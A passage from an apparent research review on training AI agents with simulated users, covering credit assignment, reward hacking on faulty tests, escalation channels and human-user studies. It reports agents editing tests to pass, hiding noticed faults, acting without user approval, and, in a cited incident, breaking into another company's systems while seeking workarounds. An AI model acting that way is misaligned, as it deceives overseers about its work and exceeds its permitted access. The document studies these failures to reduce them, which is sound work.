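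credit for a turn = the attempt's usual GRPO advantage + (value of the turn − average value of matching turns) / standard deviation of the task's rewards

The value of a turn is the attempt's final reward, reduced by 5% for each turn that remained. In a constructed example, three attempts reach the point where the agent could book a restaurant but doesn't know the day. Two ask for the day and later succeed, while the third books without it and fails. Ordinary GRPO would give every turn of the failed attempt an advantage of −1. STAGPO gives the premature booking −2.09 and the turns that asked extra credit.

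With 40% of sentences masked in both training and testing, a 2-billion-parameter STAGPO agent succeeded on 76.8% of ToolWOZ tasks, compared with 72.0% for GRPO and 74.0% for *InfoPO*'s method. It asked more questions than agents trained with the rival methods but needed fewer replies from the customer per conversation. It scored 84.1% with complete replies, so learning to cope with poor replies did not hurt its performance when replies were good. The 4B agent also improved, though the researchers trained it only once. On τ²-Bench, its lead over the best alternative was within the noise.

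This is good evidence that training can teach an agent when to ask, but it doesn't directly address offloading. The ToolWOZ customer has only booking details, which the customer should supply. If a simulator had the corrected date import, STAGPO would concentrate credit on the turn that asked for it, so the builder has to stop the simulator from giving away the fix before training. The "inaudible" marker also shows the agent that something is missing, while a user's report that "date import breaks for some customers" has no such marker.

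### Why an agent might never come back

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a 2026 essay, argues that missing or inconsistent simulated users could teach agents to keep going no matter what. In its first example, an agent has tried every legitimate way to solve a coding task. It could tell the user that it is stuck, but if the environment has no simulated user, doing so can never earn a reward. Training can then reinforce only carrying on, including by cheating.

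Suppose that in a GRPO group of eight attempts, seven honestly report that the task can't be done, and the eighth edits the tests and passes. The cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest one gets −0.38, so training actively discourages the honest reports rather than just failing to encourage them.

A builder might respond by adding impossible tasks, such as a request to fix a repository that doesn't exist, and rewarding the agent for reporting the problem. But an agent discovers a missing repository within seconds. The essay suggests that it would learn to report problems early in a task and never after long work. After this training, a model that was once willing to report problems at any stage could stop reporting them late, because late reports would still earn nothing.

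The last step concerns the many companies that build environments, which may each have a different idea of when an agent should ask, refuse or admit failure. According to the essay, an agent with no consistent rule to learn will either recognise each environment and adapt to it or default to continuing with the task.

The author calls these ideas speculative and says there is "no direct evidence" that simulated users in training are often sloppy and inconsistent. The argument about missing users is the most secure because it follows from how the algorithm assigns credit. Inconsistency is less clearly harmful, since disagreement between environment builders would weaken the incentive to report honestly without removing it. For example, if 30% of environments gave full reward for an honest report and the rest gave nothing, an agent that couldn't tell them apart would still do better by reporting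 whenever its chance of passing was below 30%.

The essay proposes that a small team read the reward code and transcripts from 10% to 20% of a developer's training environments. That would show whether simulated users are missing or inconsistent, but not whether this causes the behaviour. A stronger test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, including some impossible ones, under four conditions:

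- no simulated user;
- a user who accepts reports only on short tasks;
- a user who accepts every justified report;
- several users with conflicting rules.

The researchers would then give each copy new tasks that turn out to be impossible only after hours of work. If the essay is right, the copies trained under the first two conditions should rarely report the problem. Conflicting rules should also produce fewer reports than one consistent rule that gives the same average reward. If all four copies report equally often, the simulated user is probably not the cause.

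The retail agent's behavior suggests that adding a simulated user isn't enough. The agent had one throughout training and still learned to act without the user's approval, presumably because the reward didn't depend on that approval.

### A way to report a broken task

An agent is more likely to report a problem if it has somewhere to send the report. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested this with eight models from five developers on nine competition programming problems. The problems had faulty tests, which might reject a valid answer or contain wrong data, so a correct program could still fail.

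Some agents got a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, some got a written policy that banned editing the tests and hard-coding answers, some got both, and some got neither. Another group got only a brief instruction in the prompt against reward hacking. Each condition had 360 attempts, with each model attempting each problem five times.

| What the agent had | Attempts with reward hacking |
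|---|---|
| Neither tool nor policy | 23.6% |
| Brief instruction only | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Written policy only | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely. The two Gemini models produced all the remaining cases, and one of them hacked more often than at baseline when it had only the tool or only the policy. Agents solved about the same share of problems correctly, 50.6% with neither and 52.5% with both, so they don't seem to have used reports as an excuse to stop working.

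The reports were also accurate, with 153 of 154 naming the actual fault. Only two came from attempts that also involved hacking. Without a tool, agents often noticed a fault but didn't report it. Across all conditions, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of attempts, but in their submitted answers in only 11.8%. This fits the essay's description of agents that don't come back to the user, although the agents may not have known that anyone wanted a report.

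The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having somewhere to report from the effect of being told to report, because the prompt that introduced the tool also told agents that reporting is always preferable to gaming the tests. Gomez also selected models that hacked at least 8% of the time at baseline, so the rates don't describe models in general.

The agents never had the reporting tool on problems with sound tests, so the results don't measure how often an agent would report a fault that didn't exist. This is the larger gap for a builder worried about offloading, because false reports would be a new way to hand back hard tasks. None of the models trained with the tool either, so they had no chance to learn to misuse it.

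Gomez connects the experiment with an incident at OpenAI. By her account, agents in an internal security evaluation were given tasks that were impossible as configured. They looked for workarounds instead of reporting the problem, and ended up breaking into another company's systems. She writes that OpenAI has since proposed graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

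A simple calculation shows how such a reward could go wrong. Suppose the builder knows which tasks are broken and gives a reward of 1 for a report on one of those and 0 for a false report. Let b be the probability, as the agent judges it, that the task is broken. Let p be its chance of solving the task if it isn't, and h its chance of passing by tampering if it is. Reporting earns b on average and continuing earns (1 − b)p + bh, so reporting is better when

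b > p / (1 + p − h)

If p is 0.5 and tampering never works, the agent should report once it is more than 33% sure that the task is broken. If tampering works 90% of the time, it should wait until it is 83% sure. Rewarding reports therefore works poorly unless the builder also protects the tests.

The formula also predicts that agents will report too many hard tasks as broken. If tampering never works, an agent with only a 10% chance of solving a sound task gains by reporting the task once it sees a 9% chance that the task is broken. Deducting 0.5 for a false report raises that threshold to about 38%. Without a deduction, a builder trying to stop an agent from persisting blindly could easily teach it to give up.

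### Practice with a more realistic user

An agent that asks good questions in simulation may still have learned habits that suit only its simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter chat assistant with different simulated users, while keeping the starting model, the algorithm and the judges that gave the reward the same.

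One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a person. Another was the same model after training on the user's side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Both were given the user's general aim, such as making a text more concise, but the assistant was not. The judges scored each assistant with each simulator, and the table gives the average scores out of 100.

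| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the WildChat user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| WildChat user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-player, but the one that trained with the role-player falls almost 10 points behind when tested with the WildChat user.

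Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people for writing tasks such as a blog post or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. The assistant trained with the role-player had gained 20 points in simulation, but with people it won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the WildChat user won 58.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54.3% to 61.8%.

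More elaborate role-playing helped somewhat. On WildBench, a test built from real conversations, an assistant trained with the basic role-player won 55.4% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. The win rate rose to 61.3% when the role-player began with a real user's message and had a personality to act out, and to 68.4% with the WildChat user. Using a larger model as the role-player made no significant difference.

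These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that four models tuned to imitate people made poor τ-bench customers. The tasks may explain the difference. Suh and colleagues' users had only a general aim, while a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed private instructions, such as which water bottle to return. A model that sounds like a person can still get those details wrong.

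The study doesn't measure offloading, because the assistants had no hidden solution to extract and the participants were judging prose. On WildBench's coding and maths questions, the choice between the basic role-player and the WildChat user made no significant difference. The study is still relevant to training coding agents because it shows that a large gain with one simulator can disappear with real people.

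### People in place of the simulated customer

Two studies put people in the customer's role on τ-bench without training an agent. In Zhou and colleagues' study, which used GPT-5.2 as the agent, success rates differed between real and simulated customers, and the customers clearly behaved differently too. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of messages from GPT-4o playing the customer. In one task, the simulated customer returned an air purifier in three turns. A person doing the same task took eight, gave details only when the agent asked, and at one point wasn't sure which order it was.

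Zhou and colleagues' survey comes closest to measuring offloading. After each of 495 conversations, participants rated whether the agent had asked too few questions, too many or about the right number, and how much effort the answers took. Their ratings were nearly the same whether or not the agent had earned the τ-bench reward. A builder can therefore learn almost nothing from the reward about how the questions felt to the user.

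However, the survey alone can't identify offloading. A programmer might find it easy to name the faulty function and rate the effort as low, although finding that function was the agent's job. People can also be wrong about the outcome. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that earned no reward successful, and some of them presumably didn't know the database was wrong.

It is also hard to make a simulator more realistic by telling it how people behave. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. It became less polite, as they had hoped, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% under the ordinary prompt to 13%, further from the 6% for people. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

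In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five tries with a simulated customer. The agent's average success rate in simulation was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

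That small difference is the result of larger ones that partly cancel out. On tasks the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks it had passed three times out of five, it succeeded with 39.0%. Part of this is probably chance, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row will often do better on another try, even with the same simulator.

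The agent also succeeded less often with some groups than with others. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A builder who tests with only one group could miss a failure that affects another.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators to decide who was at fault. They blamed the user alone in 62.2% of the failures with people, who misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it, and in 40.0% of those with simulators. This is indirect evidence about offloading, but it suggests that an agent that relies on users to debug its work would do worse with real people, because they are less dependable than the simulator it trained with.

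### Planning a test with people

A test with people should distinguish useful user effort from wasted effort. In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose plotting what the user and agent achieve together against the effort the user puts in. A good agent makes further effort worthwhile. For example, a person planning a trip may want to discuss the options and change their mind. In their simulated travel-planning tests, extra user effort often brought little or no improvement over an agent working alone.

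Their measure alone would not detect offloading. If the user supplies the corrected import, the joint result improves a lot for little effort, and the agent looks like an excellent collaborator. To detect offloading, the builder also has to record who found the fault and who wrote the fix.

For the date import, the builder could prepare four versions of the task:

| Version of the task | What the agent should do | Failure it would reveal |
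|---|---|---|
| The date format is missing | Ask which format the files use | Guessing |
| The request contains every private fact | Make the repair without questions | Offloading, or asking out of habit |
| The tests contradict the request | Report the contradiction | Tampering, or endless attempts |
| The request is complete but the fault is hard to find | Keep investigating | Handing back |

Participants should know only what a real user would know, unlike Sun and colleagues' programmers, who could see the reference fix. Most should be people who use the import but have never seen the code. A smaller group of programmers could show whether the agent takes advantage of users who can do its work.

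The test doesn't need to be large if the agent depends heavily on its simulator. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 60% to 40%, a builder needs about 95 conversations with people and as many with the simulator. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes nearly 400 of each. These figures assume that the conversations are independent, so several conversations with one person count for less than the same number with different people. As in the tests with simulators, the builder should also run the untrained model.

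Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and testing with people on a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases.

### Deployed agents

Neither these studies nor the earlier ones measured a deployed agent that learned to offload work onto a simulated user and then did the same to its customers. The closest evidence comes from research prototypes, such as Sun and colleagues' agent, which asked programmers more high-effort questions after training. The lack of a measured case is only weak evidence that commercial products don't have the problem, since outsiders can rarely see both how a company trained its agent and what the agent later asked of users.

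A developer that has both could look for it by comparing conversations from before and after a round of reinforcement learning. It would match them by type of task and user, then label the questions and trace the fixes as a builder would with simulated conversations. A rise in offloading would be a warning sign, though it could also happen because users volunteer more code as they get used to working with an agent. To separate these explanations, the developer could randomly assign users to the old and new versions during the same week.
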